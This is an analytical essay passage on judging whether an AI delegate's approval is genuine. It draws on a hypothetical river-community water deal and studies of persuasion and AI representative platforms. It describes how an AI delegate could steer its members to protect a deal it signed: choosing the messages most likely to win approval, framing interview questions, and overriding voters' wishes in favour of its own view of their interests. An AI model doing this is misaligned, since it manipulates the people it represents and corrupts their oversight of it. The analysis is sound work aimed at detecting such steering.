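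In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Bernard Williams tries to explain how a legitimate government differs from a tyranny. He starts from people's need for order, safety and trust. A tyrant can keep order by terrorising people, but this puts them in danger from the tyrant. Aytac (2021) sets out the rest of this argument in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. A legitimate state has to offer every subject an acceptable justification of its power, one that makes sense by the values of their own society. Williams adds the *critical theory principle*, under which acceptance of the justification doesn't count if "the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that needs justifying.

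Williams had described the problem from the subjects' point of view in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Instructors teach people that their society is just, and people's trust in the instructors depends on the same teaching. People then ask whether they can check the instructors' authority independently. If they find that they believe their society is just only because of somebody's power, they have no reason to keep believing it. Aytac calls this way of forming beliefs circular, because people rely on a source to establish that the source is reliable.

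A member can end up in such a circle when she asks the delegate how the deal is going. The delegate says it is going well. She believes this because she thinks the delegate has served the community well, and her main evidence for that is the deal.

It is less clear that the delegate has coercive power. It can bind members, who lose the upper river whether they like it or not, but it makes no threats to win their approval. Aytac distinguishes a narrow idea of coercion, which covers force and threats, from a broader one, which Williams also allows, that includes preventing people from hearing about other options. Under the broader idea, whether the delegate is coercive depends largely on who has the information. If it alone holds the flow records and the city's accounts, and releases only the flattering parts, members can't make an informed decision. The charge of coercion is much harder to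 make if a local newspaper prints the same figures every year.

Aytac also assumes that when a state dominates its subjects, somebody intends it. On this reading, the principle could miss steering that nobody planned.

Aytac takes the principle to discount only acceptance that power *alone* has created, and most of the 6,100 members who voted for the deal had other reasons. Steering added about 800 votes, but some of those members probably also had decent reasons and needed only a push. The deal needs 5,500 votes, so it fails only if the principle discounts more than 600 votes.

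Aytac's main objection is that power can produce acceptance without dominating the people who accept. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. The insiders come to identify with the ruler and accept his justification out of loyalty to their own side. Their acceptance fails Williams's test because the ruler's power produced it, but he coerces only the outsiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who hears that the police have arrested an attacker and becomes careless about her safety. The arrest influenced her, but nobody coerced her. The ruler may even share the insiders' bias, in which case he has no superior knowledge to exploit. Aytac therefore proposes discounting acceptance only if the ruler also exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept.

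Suppose the river community's delegate wins a court order that keeps the city's anglers away from the reservoir. Members start to think of themselves as reservoir people, and approval rises by 4 points. If Aytac is right, the delegate hasn't dominated its members by doing this. The 4-point rise is still poor evidence that the deal is better than keeping the river, and Aytac could agree, since he describes the insiders' acceptance as the product of a bias. He criticizes using the principle to decide which states are legitimate, so a review of whether a deal serves its members can keep Williams's wider version.

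Another of Aytac's worries does apply to the review. Passion, group loyalty and lack of time distort political judgement everywhere, so a rule that discounted every badly formed opinion would leave few votes to count. The community's reviewers would have to tolerate most bad reasoning and look only for the kind that the delegate or its deal caused.

### Judging approval by its causes

Together these arguments suggest that reviewers should count the approval members would have given if the delegate had not selected how to influence them based on the effect on the vote. In year ten, this means replacing the 61% with the 53% who would have approved after receiving balanced information. This rule doesn't require the delegate to stay silent, and it applies whether or not anyone intended the steering.

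The 6 points of adaptation remain in dispute. Von Weizsäcker would count them, Elster wouldn't, and Bruckner would count the ones that members endorse on reflection. The dispute doesn't affect the outcome in this example, because approval is below the 55% that the deal needs with or without them. It is 53% with adaptation and might be anywhere from 45% to 49% without it, depending on how far balanced information moves people who have never lived with the deal. If the community had set the bar at 50%, it would have had to settle the dispute to decide whether the deal had enough approval.

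Members can carry out part of the test themselves. A reviewer could show them what the delegate told them over the years and what it left out, and ask whether they still approve. If some members change their minds, their approval had depended on not knowing. The rest might still approve only because the delegate changed the values they use to judge it. To find out, the reviewer would have to compare them with similar people whom the delegate did not steer.

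## Laws, schools and legislators that changed opinion after the decision

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have made comparisons of this kind for human institutions. Some surveyed people just before and just after a law took effect. Others compared groups who had lived under different governments or used different schoolbooks. Still others sent a politician's letter to some voters and not to others. In a few of these cases opinion changed without any persuasion, while in others a government or a politician deliberately tried to change it.

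### The first days of a new law

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin 2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin studied decisions that people already knew were coming. She measured attitudes a few days before each decision took effect and again a few days after. Attitudes would hardly change on their own in such a short time.

Her first case was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. She surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The second group saw the ban as less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights. However, the two groups were different people, recruited through Facebook advertisements, and in samples this small a few unusually positive respondents could produce the gap.

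The second case was a 2015 law in Ontario that banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked 248 smokers twice what share of their smoking they did in various places. About half answered the second survey two days before the law took effect, and their estimates stayed the same. The others answered two days after it took effect and reported less smoking in the forbidden places than they had at first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* relays her explanation that they may have adjusted their memories to make the law less upsetting. Members of the river community might likewise say in year ten that they had never used the upper river much. A reviewer who wants to know what members gave up should record it at the signing, because their later recollections may be wrong.

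Laurin's best evidence comes from Donald Trump's first inauguration. This time she registered her analysis plan in advance and surveyed the same 621 Americans in December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after he took office. Nearly twice as many participants became more positive about his presidency after the inauguration as became more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) reports the same pattern among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The shift seemed to depend on how real the presidency now felt to participants.

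The main weakness is that the surveys stopped after three days, so a brief shift in opinion would look the same as a lasting one. The two-to-one ratio also measures how many people changed their opinions, not by how much.

Laurin notes that people start to rationalize a decision as soon as they expect it, though less than they do once it takes effect. The 60% approval at the river community's signing is therefore a doubtful baseline. If members already knew that the delegate was going to sign, they had already partly adapted before anyone measured their approval. A survey taken while the talks could still have failed would be a better baseline.

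### Forty-five years under a different government

The division of Germany provides a much longer test. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) treated it as a natural experiment, an event that happens to put similar people in different conditions. East Germans lived with heavy state intervention and extensive redistribution of income from 1945 to 1990. Using national surveys from 1997 and 2002, they found that East Germans still wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did.

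*Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, the version they published in 2007, reports that the difference was especially large among older people. It was shrinking, and the two economists estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years.

That forecast now looks too optimistic. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar found in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* that East Germans still favoured redistribution more strongly than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that the two groups were converging more and more slowly. Even people born after 1990 differed, which suggests that parents had passed on their attitudes.

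By Elster's test, a preference was an adaptation to lost options if it reverses once those options return. East Germans got a market economy back in 1990, and their views have been moving towards those of West Germans ever since, so by this test a good part of the difference was adaptation. Because this took decades to see, giving the river community its upper river back for a few summers would be far too short a trial.

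They also suggest that people adapt to an arrangement much more slowly than in the simplest version of von Weizsäcker's model, where it takes one period. If members adapted to the deal at a steady pace over 20 to 40 years, a review after ten years would catch between a quarter and a half of the change. It would catch more if people adapt fastest at the beginning, as the German follow-up suggests.

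The cause of the difference is less clear. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes the two economists' view that it could come from indoctrination, such as lessons on the virtues of Communism, or from people "becoming used to an intrusive public sector". In the river community, the first would be steering and the second adaptation. Comparing East with West can't separate the two, because East Germans experienced both.

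Some of the difference might have nothing to do with Communism. Becker (2021), in *It is not all because of Socialism*, argues that the two regions already differed before the war, and that the people who fled west before the Berlin Wall went up were not a random selection. If those who most disliked an interventionist state left, the remaining population would favour such a state more even if nobody had changed their mind. The same could happen in any community that people are free to leave. Suppose 500 of the river community's 10,000 members move away in anger over the deal. Approval rises from 60% to 63%, because the 6,000 supporters are now part of a community of 9,500. A reviewer who compared only the two percentages would mistake this for adaptation.

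### Textbooks written to change political views

The Chinese government clearly intended to change opinion. Between 2004 and 2010, it introduced new politics textbooks for high schools, and official documents stated that schools should give students a "correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years, and students who started high school one year apart in the same province could have different politics textbooks.

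In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared the difference in attitudes between older and younger students from provinces that had changed textbooks with the difference between students of the same ages from provinces that hadn't. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effects of lasting contrasts between provinces and of nationwide changes in opinion that would have happened without the new textbooks.

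Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic but were also warier of unrestricted democracy and of free markets, as the new books recommended. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books hadn't simply made them more trusting.

On the topics where the reform worked, attitudes moved by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If about half of the river community's members approved of the deal and their attitudes followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise approval by 4 to 8 percentage points.

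The study also reports *persuasion rates*: of the people who would not otherwise hold a view, the share who adopt it because of a message. The median rate was 8%, compared with 3% to 8% in an earlier study of Fox News. With balanced information and no steering, 47% of the river community's members would have rejected the deal. Persuading 8% of them would raise support by nearly 4 points, and the deal needed 2 more points to survive.

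The reform also had failures. The new books called for environmental protection, but students who used them were, if anything, less willing to prioritize it, perhaps because they thought it threatened economic growth. That difference could be due to chance, and so could a small shift towards the national identity the government wanted to encourage.

The researchers could only partly reproduce the results. Only 18.6% of undergraduates had answered the online survey, so the team took a paper version to the dormitories and got answers from 347 students who had not responded online. The effect was in the same direction as before in 8 of 12 categories. The two surveys gave quite different results on political behaviour and on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders.

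Peking University students are also unusual. They got in by mastering their textbooks, which might exaggerate the effect, but they have a reputation for criticizing the government, which might reduce it. Some may have learned which opinions are safe to express without changing what they believe. Cantoni and colleagues think this is unlikely, because many students rated the government poorly and the questions didn't resemble exam questions.

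The textbooks mixed persuasion with information, as the river community's delegate does. The word "election" appears twice in the old politics books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new books knew more about which offices Chinese citizens vote for. So some of the increase in trust may have come from learning facts, though the government chose those facts for a political purpose.

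These students knew that the Communist Party controlled their schoolbooks, and they could find other views online, but the books still influenced them. This suggests that a delegate may continue to influence members even after they know it has a stake in the deal.

### Letters from state legislators

A delegate is closer to an elected representative than to a ministry of education, and two American teams have run experiments with real politicians. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, worked with eight Democratic state legislators from the Midwest. The researchers asked voters for their views on issues such as the minimum wage and marijuana. Each legislator then wrote to randomly chosen voters, taking a position that the recipient did not share. A week later, the researchers asked for the voters' views again in a telephone survey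 that appeared unrelated.

In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to about half of 1,146 voters and sent nothing to the rest. Recipients were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue in the letter. Only a little over half of them remembered getting any mail from him, so the effect on people who read the letter was probably larger.

The second experiment, with the other seven legislators, tested whether arguments mattered. Some voters got a letter that took no position on any issue, others got one that stated a position with hardly any justification, and a third group got the same position with several paragraphs of argument. Adding arguments did not seem to help. The short version moved voters about 4% of the way from disagreement to agreement, and the long version about 2%. The 2% shift could be chance, and so could the difference between the two versions.

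The legislators didn't become less popular with voters who had opposed their position. In the first experiment, these voters were 13.5 points more likely to approve of their legislator after the letter. That gain disappeared in the second experiment, where the comparison group also received a letter, so it probably came from getting personal mail and not from the position. A delegate that often writes to its members might become popular in the same way, regardless of what it writes.

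These are the effects of a single letter from a politician most voters had barely heard of, measured after a week. Broockman and Butler re-interviewed only 33% of the original respondents in the first experiment and 41% in the second, and those they reached tended to be older. The researchers say the results may differ on moral questions and where voters also hear from the other side.

Even so, if voters adopt a position merely because their representative holds it, a silent delegate can change its members' opinions just by signing a deal, since they learn from the signing that the delegate recommends it. Deferring can be sensible, because a delegate that sat through the negotiations knows more than its members do. But a member who approves only because the delegate signed adds no independent evidence that the deal is good.

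### Online meetings with members of Congress

Conversation seems to have a stronger effect than letters. Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues arranged online meetings between American politicians and their constituents (*Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, 2015). In 2006, 12 members of the House of Representatives held 19 meetings about immigration, with around 20 people in each. In 2008, Senator Carl Levin discussed the treatment of suspected terrorists with 175 people. Participants typed questions, and the politician answered by voice.

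The researchers gave everyone the same neutral background reading and also invited a random selection to a meeting with the politician. Comparing the two groups therefore shows what the politician added to balanced information, much like comparing the last two rows in the river community's table. But the difference reflects everything that happened in the meeting, including good arguments and honest answers, so only some of it would count as steering.

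| Effect of attending, on a scale from 0 to 1 | House members, 2006 | Senator Levin, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the main issue discussed | +0.14 | +0.09* |
| Agreement on a related issue that hardly came up | +0.03* | −0.05* |
| Trust in the politician | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Approval of the politician | +0.08* | +0.11 |
| Intention to vote for the politician | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| Reported vote for the politician | +0.10* | +0.13* |

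An asterisk marks results that miss the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. The results for agreement with Levin and approval of the House members miss it narrowly.

Participants moved towards the politician's position on the issue they had discussed, such as a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. They didn't clearly move on a related issue, such as the number of legal immigrants. This suggests that the conversation changed their minds rather than just making them feel friendlier towards the politician in general. The effects also appeared among people outside the politician's party.

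The estimates apply to people who were willing to attend and whom the researchers paid, and they come mostly from surveys a week later. Approval of Levin was up by 0.11 after a week but by only 0.05 after three months, and the smaller increase could be chance. If influence fades like this, a persuader has to keep renewing it. A politician can't meet every constituent every few months, but an AI delegate could easily talk to every member that often.

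None of these politicians was defending a deal they had made, though some of the House members had already voted on immigration bills. The meetings are also hard to compare directly with the letters, because the people who agreed to attend had shown more interest from the start.

### Putnam's two-level games

A negotiator whose deal needs approval at home has a stronger motive to persuade than a legislator writing about the minimum wage. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other at Level I, and at Level II each of them has to get the result ratified at home, through a formal vote or the informal support of groups whose cooperation the deal requires. The people at home can accept or reject the agreement, but they can't amend it without reopening the talks.

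Putnam defines a side's *win-set* as the agreements its public would ratify. Negotiators can reach a lasting deal only if the two win-sets overlap. Suppose the city downstream would guarantee the river community up to 40% of the reservoir's water, and the community's members would give up their claim for 30% or more. Both sides could then ratify any share between 30% and 40%. If the members insisted on 45%, no deal would be possible.

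If members would settle for 20%, a deal becomes easier to reach but probably worse for them, because the city can hold out for a figure near 20%. A negotiator with demanding constituents can truthfully refuse a bad offer by saying they would vote it down. A delegate known to be good at changing its members' minds loses this excuse, because the city can reply that it should go home and persuade them. Steering can therefore weaken members' position in the next negotiation, even if the present deal is fair.

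Negotiators can widen a win-set without changing anyone's values. They can compensate the groups that would lose, or add something to the package that people at home already want. Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Each measure already had supporters at home, and Putnam argues that those supporters could not have won without the international bargain. He also describes "reverberation", in which pressure from abroad changes minds at home, and warns that such pressure can provoke a backlash.

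The other party has reasons to help persuade the delegate's members. A deal that collapses at ratification hurts both sides, so each negotiator benefits when the other is popular at home. The city might pay for a festival at the reservoir in the year before the review, or send the delegate flattering figures to pass on. A reviewer who examined only the delegate's messages would miss the city's involvement.

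Putnam explains why negotiators want to widen what their constituents will accept, but he doesn't measure how far they can. In his model, ratification also comes before the deal takes full effect, whereas the river community's delegate has ten years in which members already live under the terms.

### When people turn against a decision

People don't always come to accept a decision after it is made. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons set out to reconcile two bodies of research with opposite predictions. One implies that hockey players who value fighting would still come to justify a ban on it. The other, which they trace to the psychologist Jack Brehm, predicts that people resent limits on their freedom and try to get it back, a response called *reactance*.

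Two experiments suggest that people's reactions to a restriction depend on whether they see it as certain. Participants told that a restriction would definitely take effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, and valued the freedom they were losing less. Participants told that the same restriction was less than certain reacted in the opposite way.

Under a deal with a review clause, members may come to accept the loss of the upper river while it feels permanent, as it does for most of the ten years. As the vote approaches, the loss becomes uncertain again and their resentment could return. A delegate could prevent this by persuading members that the city will never reopen talks.

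However, people do not always come to support a decision once it is certain. After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools to make the children of German immigrants more American. The economist Vasiliki Fouka, whose work Cantoni and colleagues cite, found that the policy backfired, making those children more likely to marry other German-Americans and less likely to volunteer for the American army in the Second World War. The ban was in force and impossible to ignore, but it attacked something they considered part of who they were. Members who care about the river claim for its own sake might respond to the deal in the same way.

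According to the Association for Psychological Science, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, while the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage had less effect on attitudes.

### What to expect when the delegate stays silent

The studies make a rise like the river community's 6 points of adaptation plausible, but they don't support any particular number. Laurin's work suggests that some of the rise would come within days, and the German surveys suggest that it could continue long after the ten-year review.

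Part of the rise in approval might be deference. The state legislators' letters made voters who hadn't agreed beforehand about 3 to 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree, depending on the type of letter, though only the largest effect is clearly more than chance. Without a deal, 56% of the river community's members would have rejected the terms. If the delegate's signature affected them as much as a letter, it would raise overall approval by about 2 to 4 points, out of the 6 that the example attributes to adaptation. A single letter's effect might fade within months, but members are reminded of the signature whenever they pay for their water.

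The change could also be negative. If the river matters to members as the German language mattered to those immigrant families, living under the deal might make them want the river more. If a delegate's steering raised approval of the deal by 8 points and resentment lowered it by 6, approval would rise by only 2 points, which could hide most of the steering.

So a reviewer can't assume that members would have adapted by a standard amount if the delegate had stayed silent, and blame the delegate for any change beyond that. The size of the change is also a poor guide to whether the delegate influenced them. China's textbook campaign was deliberate but would correspond to a rise of only 4 to 8 points, and a silent delegate could plausibly see the same rise.

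## Habermolt: AI representatives in use

AI systems already represent people in group decisions, both on a public website and in experiments. None of these systems was defending a past deal of its own, and none could bind the people it represented, so we can't tell from them how much a delegate would steer its members. The systems leave records of what people accepted, but those records are hard to interpret.

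### From an interview to a consensus statement

*Habermolt* describes a public platform that Joseph Low and four colleagues built. By May 2026, the platform's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations, or about 15 per agent.

An agent starts by interviewing its user. Its instructions are to chat casually, send short messages and ask one question at a time. It looks for values worth saving and writes them into a *memory*, a free-text document that it takes into every deliberation.

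After that, the agent can take part without the user. It checks the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it judges its memory of the user to be good enough. Users can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, which starts a longer interview on that topic.

In each deliberation, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences for its user. Under its instructions, it must open with a clear claim and must not hedge or present both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, it should say that it has no position.

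Agents can read everyone's opinions and propose statements that the whole group might accept. Each agent then ranks all the proposals, and the platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins, but sometimes none does. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 60 prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. The method then compares chains of victories by their narrowest wins. A beats C through B with a narrowest win of 60, while C beats A with only 55, so A ranks above C. A also stays above B, so A wins.

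Deliberations on the platform have no end date. When an agent adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. The developers consider this an unbiased starting position, and agents can move the statement up or down the next time they run. Until then, a user's ranking includes a statement that neither the user nor the agent has considered.

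The platform sends each user a weekly email. A language model compares the agent's unreviewed actions with the stored memory, and the action most likely to misrepresent the user becomes the headline. The email links to a page where the user can edit or withdraw the opinion, or ask for a rewrite.

### When nobody objects

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. Counting users who never revised an opinion as satisfied would give a satisfaction rate of 91%.

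Some of them probably were, but others may never have opened the email or may not have cared. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, their own account of the project, Low and Duys suggest that people don't bother to check their agents if the outcome won't change anything. A deal about a community's water would presumably get more attention.

But it would need a lot more. Suppose the river community let personal agents vote for absent members in the year-ten review. If the agents misjudged one member in ten, always in the deal's favour, and only 9% of those members corrected their agents, about 910 wrong votes would remain, more than the 800 that steering added in the original example.

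The email is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because the model that writes the headline checks the agent's actions against the agent's own notes. If the agent misunderstood the user in the interview, its opinion will match its notes, so the email will probably highlight something other than the misunderstanding.

Even a consensus that users really accept may be too vague to justify much. The developers compared the platform's winning statements with those from nine other methods. Two language models judged which statement represented each user better, based on the memory and opinion of the user's agent. The platform's statements beat those from a simple one-step summary in 62% of clear verdicts by one judge and 93% by the other, and were rated the most representative overall. But they averaged only 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how readily an official could act on them. Statements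 that named an actor or a deadline tended to lose support.

No users took part in that comparison, so it shows only what language models predicted users would accept. It also suggests that a deal could easily get approval if members were asked only about its goal. Most members of the river community would accept "our grandchildren should have secure water", whether or not they would accept giving up the upper river for it.

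### Whose opinion is it?

To see whether agents express their users' individual views, the developers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They turned each opinion into a list of numbers and compared the lists using cosine similarity, where a score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
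|---|---|---|
| From memory, on its own schedule | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions written from memory resembled each other more than those written after an interview. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

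This probably happens because the language model fills the gaps with its own default view. A member who never mentioned the reservoir in the interview would then get the model's opinion of reservoirs, and so would thousands of others. Low and Duys warn that if users don't come back to correct their agent, it ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The interview group has only 33 opinions, and people who complete an interview on a topic may already have more unusual views about it. Similarity is also a poor measure of accuracy, since people on the platform might really agree with each other.

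An interviewer's choice of questions can also influence the views a person expresses. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for children under 15. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A delegate that interviewed members before a review could get a more favourable answer by asking about dry summers than by asking about childhoods on the river, and the record would show the answer in the member's own words.

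### A wrong opinion or a changed mind?

When a user revises an opinion, nothing on the platform shows whether the agent got it wrong or the user has changed their mind. The developers propose asking users which it was.

This difference matters a lot when a delegate has a past deal to defend. Suppose a member's agent has recorded that she cares about the upper river, and in year nine she edits the record to say she prefers the guaranteed water. If the system treats the edit as a correction, it will look as though she wanted the guarantee all along. A reviewer would find no drift, because the edit replaced the evidence of her earlier view.

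Asking her might not settle it, because a member who has come to accept the deal could, like Laurin's Ontario smokers, misremember the past and sincerely believe that her agent had misunderstood her. Dated copies of the memory would be more reliable if the original interview was fair.

A user's correction usually updates the agent's memory, which shapes its future opinions, but leaves its past contributions to similar deliberations unchanged. Users have to find and fix those one by one, so the problem grows as the agent contributes more.

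The developers examined 12 cases in which users told an agent what was wrong with an opinion. Users often wanted weaker claims, as one would expect when agents are instructed not to hedge. One user, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. In another case, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Someone who saw only the final record couldn't distinguish this user from a satisfied one. About half of these complaints followed an email asking for them, so they are weak evidence of how often users object unprompted.

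The developers leave open whether such a platform could change the people it represents. Users might change their views after reading the winning statement or a summary of what their agent did. They might also change them because of something they read elsewhere, or as time passes, and the platform cannot separate these causes.

### Defining a good representative by results

A delegate's accuracy is easier to judge with a definition of what it should reproduce. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition based on outcomes, in which an agent represents people well if the group's decision is worth as much to them, on average, as the one it would have reached if they had taken part themselves.

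Let π* be how the participants would really behave, and π̃ the behaviour when agents replace some or all of them. A decision procedure turns either one into an outcome ω, and Q(ω) is what that outcome is worth to each participant. The researchers measure the quality of representation by the largest gap between the average of Q(ω) under π* and its average under π̃, across all the procedures and values of interest. A smaller gap means better representation.

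They prefer this to copying a person's exact words, which is unnecessary because much of what people say doesn't affect the result. But an agent that is only slightly off at each step could end up far from the right result after several rounds.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on written discussions in Britain, in which AI stand-ins took over one task from participants, criticising a draft group statement. They trained the stand-ins on 1,828 participants and tested them on 462 others. When trained stand-ins replaced the real critics, the final statement lost little or none of its estimated value to the participants. Untrained stand-ins did clearly worse. A model estimated these values, and the researchers think people should check them.

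The experiment also shows a weakness in judging representatives by outcomes. When a stand-in replaced one participant, the final statement changed little, and by about the same amount whether the stand-in was good or bad, probably because the procedure ignored unusual critiques. A person with unusual views could therefore have a bad representative that scores well.

A bigger problem for judging a delegate is that the definition takes people's preferences as given. If a delegate signs a deal that a member would have rejected and later persuades her to like it, the delegate scores badly by her old values and well by her new ones. A reviewer would have to use the old ones. Jarrett and colleagues intended their agents for simulations and said they were not proposing them as substitutes for human accountability.

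### The Habermas Machine

The British discussions came from an earlier project in which people spoke for themselves and an AI system mediated. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions for debate. Their experiments involved 5,734 people.

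Participants met online in groups of about five, and each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions as votes in a simulated election and showed participants the leading statements. The participants ranked these statements and criticised the winner, which the system then revised. The researchers recorded everyone's position before and after the session, which lasted about an hour.

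A delegate could use the same method to write to its members about a deal. It could draft 30 reminders, predict which one each member would like best, and send that one. The Habermas Machine's declared purpose is to win approval, and participants can criticise the result immediately. A delegate that selected messages this way to protect terms it had already signed would be steering its members.

After the sessions, groups were less divided. The gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed grew by about 8 percentage points on average. That is roughly what would happen if one person in every fifth group switched to the larger side. In one set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

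These 8 points aren't comparable with the 8 points of steering in the river community. Each person who switches sides widens the gap by two people, so the change amounts to about 4 people in 100 switching. Different groups could also converge on opposite answers, which would leave overall opinion unchanged.

In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their groups became no more united. Convergence seems to depend on someone writing a text that combines the views. The writer can be a human or an AI system, since groups converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement won.

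Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the better expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of all rounds, people reported no change but still preferred the machine-written statement to their own. That statement may have expressed their view better than they had. But some people's views may have changed without their noticing, so asking members whether a delegate has influenced them is unlikely to be enough to detect its influence.

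### Why did separate groups move the same way?

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
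| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Views on Brexit didn't move at all.

People may have found the same arguments convincing once they had thought about them, or the same AI system may have nudged every group. Tessler and colleagues tested the second explanation by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way. They found no clear relationship and concluded that bias in the model did not drive the shifts.

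This is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out influence by the model. The estimated relationship was positive but could easily be chance. The test relies on differences in how far the statements leaned, so it would have trouble detecting a slant they all shared. It also measures which side a statement favours, so it could miss a delegate that steers people by choosing what to mention while sounding balanced. The researchers measured positions right after each session, so the shifts may not have lasted.

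In the follow-up *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the process changed some beliefs and repeat that they found no link to bias. They treat the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject, and they argue that AI should not "manipulate participants into agreement". They worry more about AI systems that coach people individually, since any interaction that builds rapport adds to the risk of manipulation. They think it is still an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. Both concerns apply to the river community's delegate, which has rapport with its members and works with real political stakes.

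They also point out that "common ground" can mean what people accept for the sake of discussion, without believing it deeply. A member might endorse a statement about the reservoir because it summarises the debate fairly. A delegate that counted this endorsement as support for its deal would overstate the member's approval.

### Acting on members' long-term interests

A delegate might respond that what members say matters less than what is good for them. When Fulay and colleagues simulated representatives that put members' good first, votes on contested issues moved towards the model's own position. The size of the shift varied by voter, and the method requires choosing how much weight to give the future.

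In one version of the method, a model scores a "yes" and a "no" vote from 0 to 100 for how well each would serve the voter in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers multiply each vote's six scores by 1, α, α² and so on up to α⁵, where α is between 0 and 1, and add up the results. They choose the vote with the higher total. A low α favours the near future, while an α of 1 counts every period equally.

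Suppose a model scores keeping the river deal at 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 80 for one member, and ending it at 60 throughout. With α at 1, keeping the deal wins by 380 to 360. With α at 0.5, ending it wins by about 118 to 96. The member's vote therefore depends on how much weight someone gives to the future, and on scores for decades that nobody can check yet.

Votes changed the most for voters who disagreed with the model. On contested issues, averaged across the models, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the model's default 19% of the time when it predicted their wishes and 62% when it judged their long-term interests. For Democratic profiles, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Votes also changed much more for profiles with incomes under $50,000 than for those with incomes over $100,000. In the river community, an equivalent system would override the deal's opponents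 and leave its supporters' positions unchanged.

This approach could also shift votes a long way towards expert opinion. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But a language model generated the voters, so nobody could confirm that any of these votes would have served them. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking real people whether they would want such a representative once they understood the trade-off.

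The models in this experiment had default views on immigration and the minimum wage, but no stake in them. A delegate that had negotiated the river deal would probably start from the view that the deal was good, and its estimates of members' interests could be biased in the deal's favor. It would also talk to members for years, so if it predicted that they would grow fond of the reservoir, its own conversations could help make the prediction come true.

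## What an AI trained on approval or on founding values has reason to do

A delegate may learn to steer its members even if nobody wants it to. Developers train AI systems partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a reward function scores the system's responses and training makes the kinds that score well more common. A community could score its delegate by members' approval or, if it distrusted approval, by the values members held when the delegate signed the deal, but either score can reward steering.

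Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which an AI system's actions can change the reward function used to evaluate them.

### A model in which values can change

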